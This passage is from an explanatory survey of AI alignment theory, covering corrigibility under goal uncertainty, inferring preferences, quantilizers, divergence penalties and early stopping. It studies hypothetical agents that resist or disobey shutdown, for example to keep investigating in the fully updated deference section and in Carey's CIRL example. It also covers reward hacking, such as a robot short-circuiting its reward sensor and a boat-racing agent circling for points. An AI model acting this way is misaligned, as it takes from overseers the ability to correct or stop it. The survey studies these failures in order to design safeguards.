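His main objection concerns realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Guarantees for Bayesian learning often depend on it. An agent is a small part of the world it models, so its hypotheses will leave things out, and there may be no utility function that exactly describes what people want. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly points out that the agent in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has but assumes that a utility function is the right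 way to represent their values.

Without realisability, more evidence can make an agent almost certain without bringing it any closer to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 30% or that it is 70%. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, which gives odds of more than 10²⁹ to one in favour of one of these wrong hypotheses. Later tosses may make the agent equally certain of the other.

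Demski thinks calibration would help with some of this. A calibrated agent's estimates are not systematically too high or too low, so if plans that look excellent keep turning out worse than it estimated, it learns to lower its estimates for such plans. But calibration relies on experience, and the agent has little experience of the extreme plans that a strong optimiser looks for.

Even an agent that includes V among its candidates may sacrifice it. If every goal is scaled so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, and the agent gives V probability p, it will accept a loss in V of at most (1 − p)/p. This is because it accepts a loss only if p times that loss is no more than the expected gain from the other candidates, which is at most 1 − p. When p is 0.9, the bound is about 0.11, but when p is 0.5 or less, it gives no protection. For example, an agent that is 40% sure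 people want paperclips and 60% sure they want staples will make only staples if the value of each goal is proportional to the resources spent on it.

Armstrong answers in the comments that this depends on each goal's value being proportional to the resources it gets. If the value instead grows with the square root of the goal's share, the same agent gives 31% of the resources to paperclips and achieves 55% of that goal's maximum value. Diminishing returns make the agent spread its resources, but they don't remove the need for a reasonable prior. A goal with a probability of 1% gets about 0.01% of the resources and 1% of its maximum value, and a goal with a probability of zero gets nothing unless it overlaps with the others. Demski expects some overlap, because all plausible candidates have to fit the same evidence about people, but he doesn't think this is quite enough.

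Armstrong agrees that his approach needs realisability and tries to get it by defining people's values as whatever a specified procedure constructs from their preferences. The right answer is then always something the procedure can produce, and the question becomes whether the authors would accept its results.

In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong imagines a person who has never thought about population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people. In 100 simulations that introduce the subject in slightly different ways, the person favours total happiness 45 times, average happiness 15 times and a compromise 40 times. We know everything about what they might come to think, but still have to decide what counts as their opinion. We could choose the most common answer, weight the answers by frequency, or weight them equally.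 Armstrong calls this fuzziness, and it differs from uncertainty because more information doesn't remove it.

This was his answer to Wei Dai, who had asked what would protect people once the agent had resolved all its uncertainty. A fuzzy agent would still give weight to several views. But somebody has to choose the weights, and once the agent has them, it has a fixed goal like any other. If whoever chose the weights later regretted the choice, the agent would have the usual reason to stop them from changing its goal.

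### Fully updated deference

Wei Dai's question is close to the main objection to using uncertainty as a safeguard, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-authored the off-switch game and founded the Berkeley research centre CHAI.

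The essay's agent has three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The agent concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and that the other two theories are equally likely. If the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing has an expected value of 0.5. If people would achieve 0.6 on their own, the agent does better by letting them switch it off. With a million equally likely theories left, shutdown would be better even if people would achieve only slightly more than a millionth.

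But the agent can also refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is right, and act on it. If investigating lowers the payoff by 0.05, this option is worth 0.95, so the agent resists. It can foresee this from the start, so it may resist even while it is still very uncertain.

If the intended goal, V, is one of the agent's theories and the evidence can identify it, this resistance causes no loss as judged by V, because the agent ends up pursuing V better than people could. But if the agent's theories are that people want paperclips or that they want staples, and they want neither, it still settles on one of the two, and people can't stop it. In the essay's darkest version, an agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is and has no further use for them once they answer.

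The off-switch game shows how quickly the agent loses its reason to defer. Suppose its belief about an action's value is a normal distribution with mean 1. The formula from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the agent's gain from waiting for a person who always judges correctly. If the person makes mistakes at a fixed rate, we can calculate how often they must be right for waiting to be worthwhile.

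| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Gain from waiting | How often the person must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 99.9998% |

Now suppose the action is really worth −10, because it destroys something that the agent's prior has no term for. A veto would save 10. But after the agent has learned everything its prior allows, it values the veto at 0.000002 and would skip it to avoid the slightest delay.

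Russell replies that such an agent must have started with a prior that gave the truth zero probability, and that designers should use a weak prior that excludes almost nothing. He also thinks a small mistake would be tolerable, because an agent whose goal gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still leave them far better off than they would be unaided. As for refusing to be switched off while it investigates, he notes that "keep observing" is itself an action. Unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the off-switch theorem gives the agent a reason to ask permission for that too.

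Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops investigating when it expects that learning more would not be worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any rule that people currently know how to write to end up far from human values, not 0.1% away.

Russell's point about "keep observing" doesn't help much once the agent's uncertainty is small, because the gain from asking is then close to zero. The 99.9% figure depends on a nearly correct goal leading to a nearly correct outcome, which is not generally true under strong optimisation. His case for a weak prior is better. He compares specifying one to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. The remaining question is whether evidence about people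 can narrow a very broad prior down to V.

### An off switch that fails with the rest of the code

Fully updated deference concerns an agent that has learned a great deal, but in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a single wrong sign makes an agent ignore its off switch straight away. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called assistance games.

The agent in Carey's game chooses between a risky action worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one worth 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has written 2 + 52θ by mistake. An agent with that formula thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person says about θ. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the agent loses 50.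 Even if everything else goes perfectly, the expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Suppose the person can order the agent to shut down before the risky action does any damage. The faulty agent expects 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it disobeys. If the programmers make the agent always obey shutdown orders, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any agent that ignores the advice. The game's expected value is then 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid the part of the game where shutdown orders work, it does, and the expected value is negative again.

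The theorems about assistance games don't cover this case, because they assume the agent has the correct beliefs about θ and the correct formula for using them. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when those assumptions have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the agent has no reason to remove or avoid.

### When a robot should just obey

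*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from the person's imperfect orders. A robot that always obeys can do no better than those orders, but one that has a correct model and sometimes disobeys does better on average. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person.

The robot's model includes a list of features that the person might care about, and the effect of a mistake depends on whether the list has too many features or too few. In simulations with ten real features, a robot whose list included irrelevant extra ones obeyed more than it should have but still outperformed a purely obedient robot. A robot whose list was missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than the purely obedient one.

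Suppose a garden has three routes through it, of four, six and eight steps, and the owner orders a robot to take the six-step route because it avoids the flowerbeds. If the robot thinks routes differ only in length, it can conclude that the owner prefers short routes or long ones, but neither preference makes the middle route best, so it treats the order as a mistake. A robot that also considers flowers can make sense of the order and follow it.

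Misjudging how erratic a person is does no harm if the robot infers the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, without using a prior. The mistake makes all the inferred preferences too strong or too weak by the same factor, so the robot's choices don't change. A robot that combines the orders with a prior in the standard Bayesian way lacks this protection.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had received no others. A robot with the right features should almost always find that it would have, because nearly any sensible order is best for some set of preferences. If the robot often finds that it would not have, it obeys all orders from then on. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

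The test can only find errors that the robot can perceive. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same. While the person keeps ordering the good action, the robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the test. It then takes over and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has confirmed its model and can no longer recognise a shutdown order.

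### What behaviour cannot reveal

Russell's weak prior would have to include many theories about how people make decisions as well as about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which of these theories is right.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, paired with a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The agent observes only the behaviour, p(R). Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever it rains. They may want to stay dry and plan well, want to get wet and consistently choose the worst way of doing so, or have no preference and pick up the umbrella by reflex. All three pairs predict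 the same behaviour, and for any reward function there is some planner that fits. Whatever the agent then does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions is at least half the largest loss possible.

More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simpler theory, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help either. If (p, R) explains someone's behaviour, the pair that reverses both what they want and how they pursue it explains it too, and is almost as simple. The reflex theory is probably simpler than either, because it needs only a description of the behaviour itself.

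A realistic account of someone's biases contains a lot of extra detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A good model of those buyers would have to include the size of each distortion, but their purchases don't show that these are distortions rather than preferences.

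People can still judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. A designer has to write some of these into the agent. One might be that when people calmly say they regret a choice, the choice was probably a mistake. If the assumption is wrong, the agent cannot discover this by observing more behaviour.

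The same difficulty arises when people compare two answers and say which is better. Gaikwad (2025) argues in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* that an agent can learn the truth efficiently from biased raters if something flags the questions on which they are biased. But his model doesn't seem to support this. If answer A is better and raters choose the better answer 60% of the time, they choose A 60% of the time. If B is better and they choose the better answer 40% of the time, they still choose A 60% of the time, so no number of ratings can distinguish the two cases. The flag would also have to show which way the raters were biased.

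Even a reasonable assumption about the planner can leave a lot unknown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning what is good for them and whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. In general, the agent can infer only the person's favourite action in each situation, not which action they would prefer if the favourite became unavailable.

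### How accurate the model of the person must be

Designers usually assume that people are roughly rational. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny inaccuracy in such an assumption can be very harmful. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with preferences, an arbitrarily small error in predicting behaviour can lead to an inferred reward function whose distance from the true one is close to 1.

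Suppose someone values tea 0.01 more than coffee. Under the most common model of noisy choice, they pick tea 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion about which drink they prefer. This mistake would hardly matter to the person, but the distance measure doesn't account for the strength of their preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that weaker guarantees may be possible.

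They also prove that the standard models tolerate no error in how much people discount the future, or in what people's actions lead to. Suppose a person values a benefit tomorrow at 0.91 times the same benefit today, and refuses a loan of 1,000 that they would have to repay tomorrow with 1,111. To them, the loan is worth about −11. An agent that thinks their discount factor is 0.90 calculates that the loan is worth almost nothing, so it has to attribute the refusal to a dislike of the loan that the person doesn't have. For a loan of a million on the same terms, this mistaken dislike is about 11,000. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough loan makes the error large.

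*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that misjudging how noisy people's choices are does no harm in the same models. This matches the result for the obedient robot, and for the same reason. For a designer, measuring how often people make mistakes therefore matters less than understanding what people think their actions will do and how they value the future.

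These theorems describe worst cases, and ordinary cases may be much better. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that tiny errors in a model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but it finds conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In its experiments, across several human biases and environments, better models of the person consistently led to better inferred rewards. That supports working on better models of people, at least for tasks like those it tested.

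*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) bounds the loss of an agent that learns from several imperfect sources of feedback. The bound depends on how far the sources can deviate, in total, from the true preferences. To use it, the designer needs a trustworthy limit on that deviation, which the feedback may not reveal.

Skalse and Abate suggest that designers could avoid some of the worst cases by restricting which reward functions the agent considers. A designer might, for example, exclude the reward function that includes the invented dislike of loans. But if the designer also excludes V, the agent will again become confident in a goal that nobody intended.

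## Limiting how hard the goal is pursued

An agent that interprets its goal needs a correct account of how people express what they want. Designers can avoid that requirement by leaving U as it is and making the agent pursue it less hard. The largest losses come from policies with extreme scores on U, so an agent that rarely chooses such policies should avoid most of them, whatever the error in U is. Designers have to define "less hard" relative to something, usually a base distribution of behaviour, such as imitated human actions, that they assume is fairly safe.

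### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, the best-known design of this kind. It sorts the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The agent imitates the base distribution when q is 1 and approaches a maximiser as q shrinks towards zero.

Suppose an electricity company wants fewer outages, and its engineers might adopt any of 1,000 plans with equal probability.

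| Kind of plan | Number of plans | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves nothing | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents outages safely | 499 | 1 | 1 |
| Loosens the safety limits | 1 | 3 | −10 |

A maximiser picks the last plan and scores −10 on the intended goal. Picking a plan at random scores 0.49 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks at random from the top 500 plans, which are the 499 good ones and the bad one, and averages 0.98. With q = 0.1 the average is 0.89, and with q = 0.01 it is −0.1, because the bad plan is one of ten.

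Taylor's main result limits the harm a quantilizer can do. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution, and c(a) for the harm it causes, which is zero or more. The quantilizer drops some actions and scales up the probability of the rest, so it never takes any action with a probability above γ(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

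If the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.000001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.0001. U doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound holds however wrong U is.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. A rule that takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does could exceed the limit, because all the harm might come from that action. A rule that keeps the guarantee can therefore multiply each action's probability by at most 1/q, and it gets the most U by applying the full 1/q to the actions at the top of the list. The forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this result the important part of Taylor's work, since the general idea of staying close to a safe policy is now common in training language models.

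The designers still have to choose q. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, treats V as U minus a hidden loss, and assumes that the hidden loss averages at most k in the base distribution. The quantilizer's V is then at least its average U minus k/q. If the base distribution spreads U evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q}$$

which is highest when q = √(2k). With k = 0.0002, the best q is 0.02 and the guarantee is 0.98, while imitation guarantees only about 0.5. With k at 0.5 or more, the agent should just imitate. But if the designers believe that k is 0.0002 and it is really 0.02, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 could have a hidden loss of 1, which would cancel everything it gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for power-law errors, to select no more narrowly than the top 10%, is in effect another way to choose q.

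With a program that imitates people, a designer can approximate a quantilizer by generating many plans, ranking them by U and picking at random from the top few. Taking the single best of n plans has a similar guarantee, because the chosen plan's expected harm cannot exceed the combined expected harm of all n. This takes a lot of computation when q is very small. A reply in the comments on a Forethought newsletter post calls training a quantilizer an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

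### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee limits expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution, so it is worthless if the base distribution is too harmful. If ordinary engineers cause a disaster 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time.

A base distribution can also contain people who already exploit U. A commenter on Carey's essay discusses teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, some of whom teach to the test. A school that hires at random from the top tenth by score does well if few candidates teach to the test. A reply points out that if all the candidates teach to the test as much as they can, nothing limits the gap between their pupils' scores and the quality of their teaching.

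The bound also counts only harms. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unforeseen benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unforeseen harm of 1,000, averaging zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select exactly the harmful half. Carey concludes that only imitation has a guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, which he thinks is the case for a fully general, autonomous task. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximising U may be better than quantilizing. He leaves open whether any important real task falls between these two cases.

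Repeated decisions cause a different problem. Suppose a trader sells heavily on 1% of days, and the market crashes if and only if the trader does so ten days in a row. If the days are independent, an imitator has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of crashing the market in any given ten-day period. But if heavy selling scores highest on U, a quantilizer that makes a new choice each day with q = 0.01 sells heavily every day, and the crash is certain. Each choice makes heavy selling 100 times as likely that day, so ten choices make the crash 10²⁰ times as likely.

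The agent could instead choose among complete ten-day schedules. That would restore the original bound, keeping the chance of a crash to at most 1 in 10¹⁸. But it would make the agent much less effective, because a schedule in the top 1% of human schedules is usually far worse than one that combines ten days from the top 1% of days.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty that the agent may incur at each step. The running time of its algorithm grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The method would cover the trader's crash only if the description of each day included how many days of heavy selling came before it.

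On an unfamiliar task, a quantilizer gains little unless it takes large risks. If only one in a trillion plans that people would propose cures a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in ten billion attempts. Finding one reliably would take a q of about one in a trillion, and the guarantee would then allow up to a trillion times the harm in the base distribution.

A quantilizer has an advantage over an agent that aims only for a "good enough" score. MIRI observes that such an agent might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to reach that score. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do. If one plan in a million involves launching an unrestricted maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most one time in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to plans for removing its own limit.

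### When some rewards are corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, apply the same idea to an agent that observes a reward in each state of its environment, where a few of those rewards are wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper proves that an agent that tries to maximise the true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence, can do just as badly as one that takes the observed reward literally. It can't check which rewards are wrong, so it settles on the state that looks best, which may be the shower.

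Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and good states are common: for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states reach it. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ), and any other state on the list gives a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

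$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

This is highest when δ = 1 − √f, which gives a loss of at most 1 − (1 − √f)² per step. That is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilizing agents on a small grid with one corrupt square, where the observed reward was 1 but the true reward was 0. Goal squares had a true reward of 0.9 and empty squares 0.1. They compared these agents with Q-learning, a standard learning program, and with a "soft-max" version of it that chooses actions partly at random, favouring those it expects to give more reward.

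| Goal squares | Standard | Soft-max | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The figures are average true rewards over 100 runs. The quantilizing agents did much better in most cases, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt square stays on it. The formula recommends δ = 0.8 for this grid, but that value worked badly with a single goal square. Having only one goal square violates the theorem's assumption that good states are common.

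The soft-max results show that randomness alone is not enough. If one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to a corrupt one, an agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent randomises over states instead, so it has an even chance of choosing the good one.

Most real agents can't stay in one good state forever, so Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states. Its guarantee is often weak, and it needs too much data and computation to be practical. But they suggest that quantilizing would suit a boat-racing game in which a program learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that gave up about that much of its score could choose from many winning policies.

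### Paying a penalty for straying

Engineers more often use a soft limit, in which the agent can depart from the base distribution but pays a penalty for it. If P₀ is the base distribution over policies and P is the agent's own, the agent maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[U] - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_\pi P(\pi)\,\ln\frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)}$$

Marklund and colleagues interpret λ as optimisation pressure. OpenAI's 2019 experiments used an equivalent objective with a penalty weight β = 1/λ. The optimal P gives each policy a probability proportional to P₀(π)e^(λU(π)), so an extra point of U always multiplies a policy's probability by the same factor.

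For the electricity company's 1,000 plans, the results are as follows.

| λ | Chance of the bad plan | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 85% | 2.71 | −8.4 |

V rises at first because a little optimisation pressure mostly shifts probability from useless plans to good ones, but V collapses as the pressure increases. U keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watched only U would get no warning of the collapse.

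Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of the initial rise, Goldilocks' Law. Their base distribution is uniform over the policies that do best when chosen with no information about the environment or V. If those policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, then for any limit on how much information U conveys about V, however small, pursuing some U within that limit with some λ above zero does better on average than the base distribution. A restricted agent can therefore benefit from a U that conveys almost no information about V, whereas their earlier theorems show that a safe U for an unrestricted agent might need to convey an impossible amount.

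When λ is small, the formula implies that the average V changes by about λ times the covariance of U and V under the base distribution. In the example the covariance is 0.22, so raising λ from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.022 to the average V. Any U that tends to be higher when V is higher will therefore raise the average V if λ is small enough.

The theorem shows only that a suitable U and λ exist, not how to find them, and the improvement may be tiny. The agent can also use only the policies that looked best in advance, because the base distribution gives every other policy zero probability and the penalty for using one of those is infinite. The result therefore only concerns choosing well within a set of policies that is already harmless on average.

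A divergence penalty also gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer limits how much the agent can multiply the probability of any single action, while the penalty limits only the average logarithm of that multiple. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the base distribution. If the base distribution causes a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000. A different policy with the same divergence could cause a disaster 38% of the time.

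Carey describes an even weaker version, in which the agent chooses the single action that best combines a high U with a high probability in the base distribution. This agent always takes the same action, and that action may carry all the hidden loss. An action that people take one time in a million can be a million times as harmful as the average and still add no more than that average to the base distribution's expected harm.

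OpenAI's bug with the flipped sign shows another limit of such penalties. The base distribution was the original model, which could already write sexually explicit text. The faulty agent could therefore always write such text and still stay close enough to the base distribution that the penalty didn't stop it.

### Penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the standard penalty can fail completely when the error in U is heavy-tailed. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of V, as in the earlier example, but the supply of options is unlimited. A policy could then follow the base distribution 99.99% of the time and otherwise pick an option whose error is above a million. Such options make up about 2 in 10¹⁹ of the base distribution, yet the policy's divergence from it is just 0.003. This policy raises average U by about 150 without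 raising average V.

A heavier penalty doesn't prevent this. The gain in U grows in proportion to the size of the error, while the penalty grows only with the error's logarithm, so the gain always exceeds the penalty when the error is large enough. Kwa and colleagues show that an agent can get an arbitrarily high U with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base distribution, while its V is no better than the base distribution's.

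With normally distributed errors, the same penalty works well. If V and the error are independent and have the same variance, a policy with divergence K reaches an average V of √K, about 71% of the highest average possible with that divergence.

Designers can cap U so that no error is worth an unlimited amount, but the cap has to be low. An option that the base distribution picks one time in a million can become a common choice once λ times the cap exceeds about 14, the natural logarithm of a million.

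They can also change the penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of the relative change in probability and so penalises very large multiples of the original probability extremely heavily. The policy that exploited the heavy-tailed error has a KL divergence of 0.003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 47 billion.

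This penalty leads to a guarantee on V. Scale U and V so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution, and let ρ be their correlation there. V is then ρU plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with U and has variance 1 − ρ². A policy can shift the average of that remainder only by departing from the base distribution, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[V] \;\ge\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[U] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(P\,\|\,P_0)}$$

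For example, suppose U is normally distributed, ρ = 0.99, and the agent chooses at random from the top tenth of options ranked by U. Its average U is about 1.75 and its chi-squared divergence is 9, so its average V is at least 1.3 standard deviations above the base distribution's, however heavy the tails of the error are. If ρ is 0.71 instead, the bound is below zero, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

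*Correlated Proxies* also compares the situations two policies lead to, not just the actions they choose in each one. Two drivers who turn the wheel almost identically at every moment can still end up in different towns. In the paper's experiments, which included training a language model on human feedback, a penalty based on this comparison prevented reward hacking better than the usual one.

### Stopping early

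Designers can also limit optimisation by stopping training before the agent has finished maximising U. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often this would help. They generated many small decision problems, including grids, trees and random networks of states, each with a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate written ones. As they gradually raised the optimisation pressure, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

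That percentage counts any fall, however small, and depends on how the researchers generated the problems, so we can't use it to estimate how often the fall would occur in real systems. Still, the pattern was common even without a deliberately planted loophole. Karwowski and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in language models, with a gentler fall for larger reward models and more training data.

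They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates record how much time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the point in the direction of U until it reaches a face, then slides it along that face.

Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the bedroom and standing idle. The written reward is 2 for each hour in the kitchen and 1 for each hour in the bedroom, while the intended reward is 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the bedroom. The angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors, is about 37 degrees.

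| Stage of training | Kitchen hours | Bedroom hours | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten hours in use | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While the robot has idle hours left, it adds time in both rooms and V rises. Once it has used all ten hours, it can raise U only by moving time from the bedroom to the kitchen, so V falls. In general, V rises on the first stretch whenever the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and training doesn't start at a face. Each new face changes the direction of movement, and V may then start to fall.

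The stopping rule uses an upper limit θ on the angle between the written and intended rewards. Training stops when the gain in U per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of U's direction. For the robot, that length is √5, or about 2.24, and θ is 37 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. U rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch but by only 0.71 along the face, so training stops at the best point on its path. The rule prevented a fall in the intended reward in all of the paper's experiments.

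However, Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers underestimate the angle θ, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. With a limit of 15 degrees, for example, the threshold would be 0.58 and the robot would carry on to the end. The researchers suggest estimating θ from an expensive but accurate source, such as expert judgement.

The rule also gives up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops as soon as any of the possible intended rewards within the permitted angle would begin to fall, even though most would still be rising. If the robot's written reward had been exactly right, stopping at the face would have left it 3.3 short of a possible 20. Even when the rule works perfectly, it finds only the best point on the path that training takes. The robot stops with a V of 13.3, but spending all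 ten hours in the bedroom would have been worth 20.

### Who sets the limit

Each of these methods needs only one or two numbers about V instead of a full description. A quantilizer needs the expected harm of the base distribution, the chi-squared guarantee needs the correlation between U and V, and the stopping rule needs the angle. These are far easier to estimate than V, and designers can sometimes measure them by having people judge a sample of ordinary behaviour. But a sample provides little evidence about harms that ordinary behaviour causes once in a million times, and a quantilizer with a small q can make those harms much more likely.

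The limit reduces a system's usefulness more when the task is more ambitious. Marklund and colleagues consider reducing the risk without giving up capability an important open problem. Carey expects pure imitation to produce AI that works faster than people but doesn't think better than they do. A company that wants new science from its systems would therefore have a reason to weaken the limit. The benefit would show up immediately in U, which the company measures, while the extra risk might not show up until something went wrong. That is a reason to let someone who doesn't benefit from a higher U decide how strict the limit should be, though that person would still need the same estimates of harm.

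Whoever sets λ could raise it gradually and have people inspect the agent's plans before it carries them out. At λ = 2, the electricity company's agent picks the bad plan 8.8% of the time, so inspectors who checked 50 plans would almost certainly find it. At λ = 1, the agent picks it 1.1% of the time, and they would miss it more often than not. If the bad plan were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times worse, inspectors would probably miss it even at values of λ where it already made the agent worse than an ordinary engineer.

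## Acting acceptably under many candidate goals

Limiting optimisation protects people by keeping the agent close to ordinary behaviour, but it uses almost no information about what they want. Designers who can think of several goals they might have meant can also give the agent all of them and have it look for a plan that is acceptable under every one. The agent doesn't need to find out first which goal is V.

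### Planning for the worst case

Suppose someone asks a robot to clear out their garden shed. The owner may want only the space, may want the space but prefer to give the better tools to charity, or may want to keep everything that still works. The robot assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Space only (0.7) | Tools to charity (0.2) | Keep what works (0.1) | Expected value | Worst case |
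|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw everything out | 10 | 6 | −20 | 6.2 | −20 |
| Remove only the rubbish | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Leave the shed alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises expected value throws everything out. A worst-case planner instead rates each policy by the lowest value it has under any candidate goal, and picks the policy with the highest rating:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{i}\,V_i(\pi)$$

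The robot removes only the rubbish. The result is worth at least 3 if V is any of the three goals, and the robot can work this out without the probabilities. In exchange, it gives up 5 if the owner only wanted the space.

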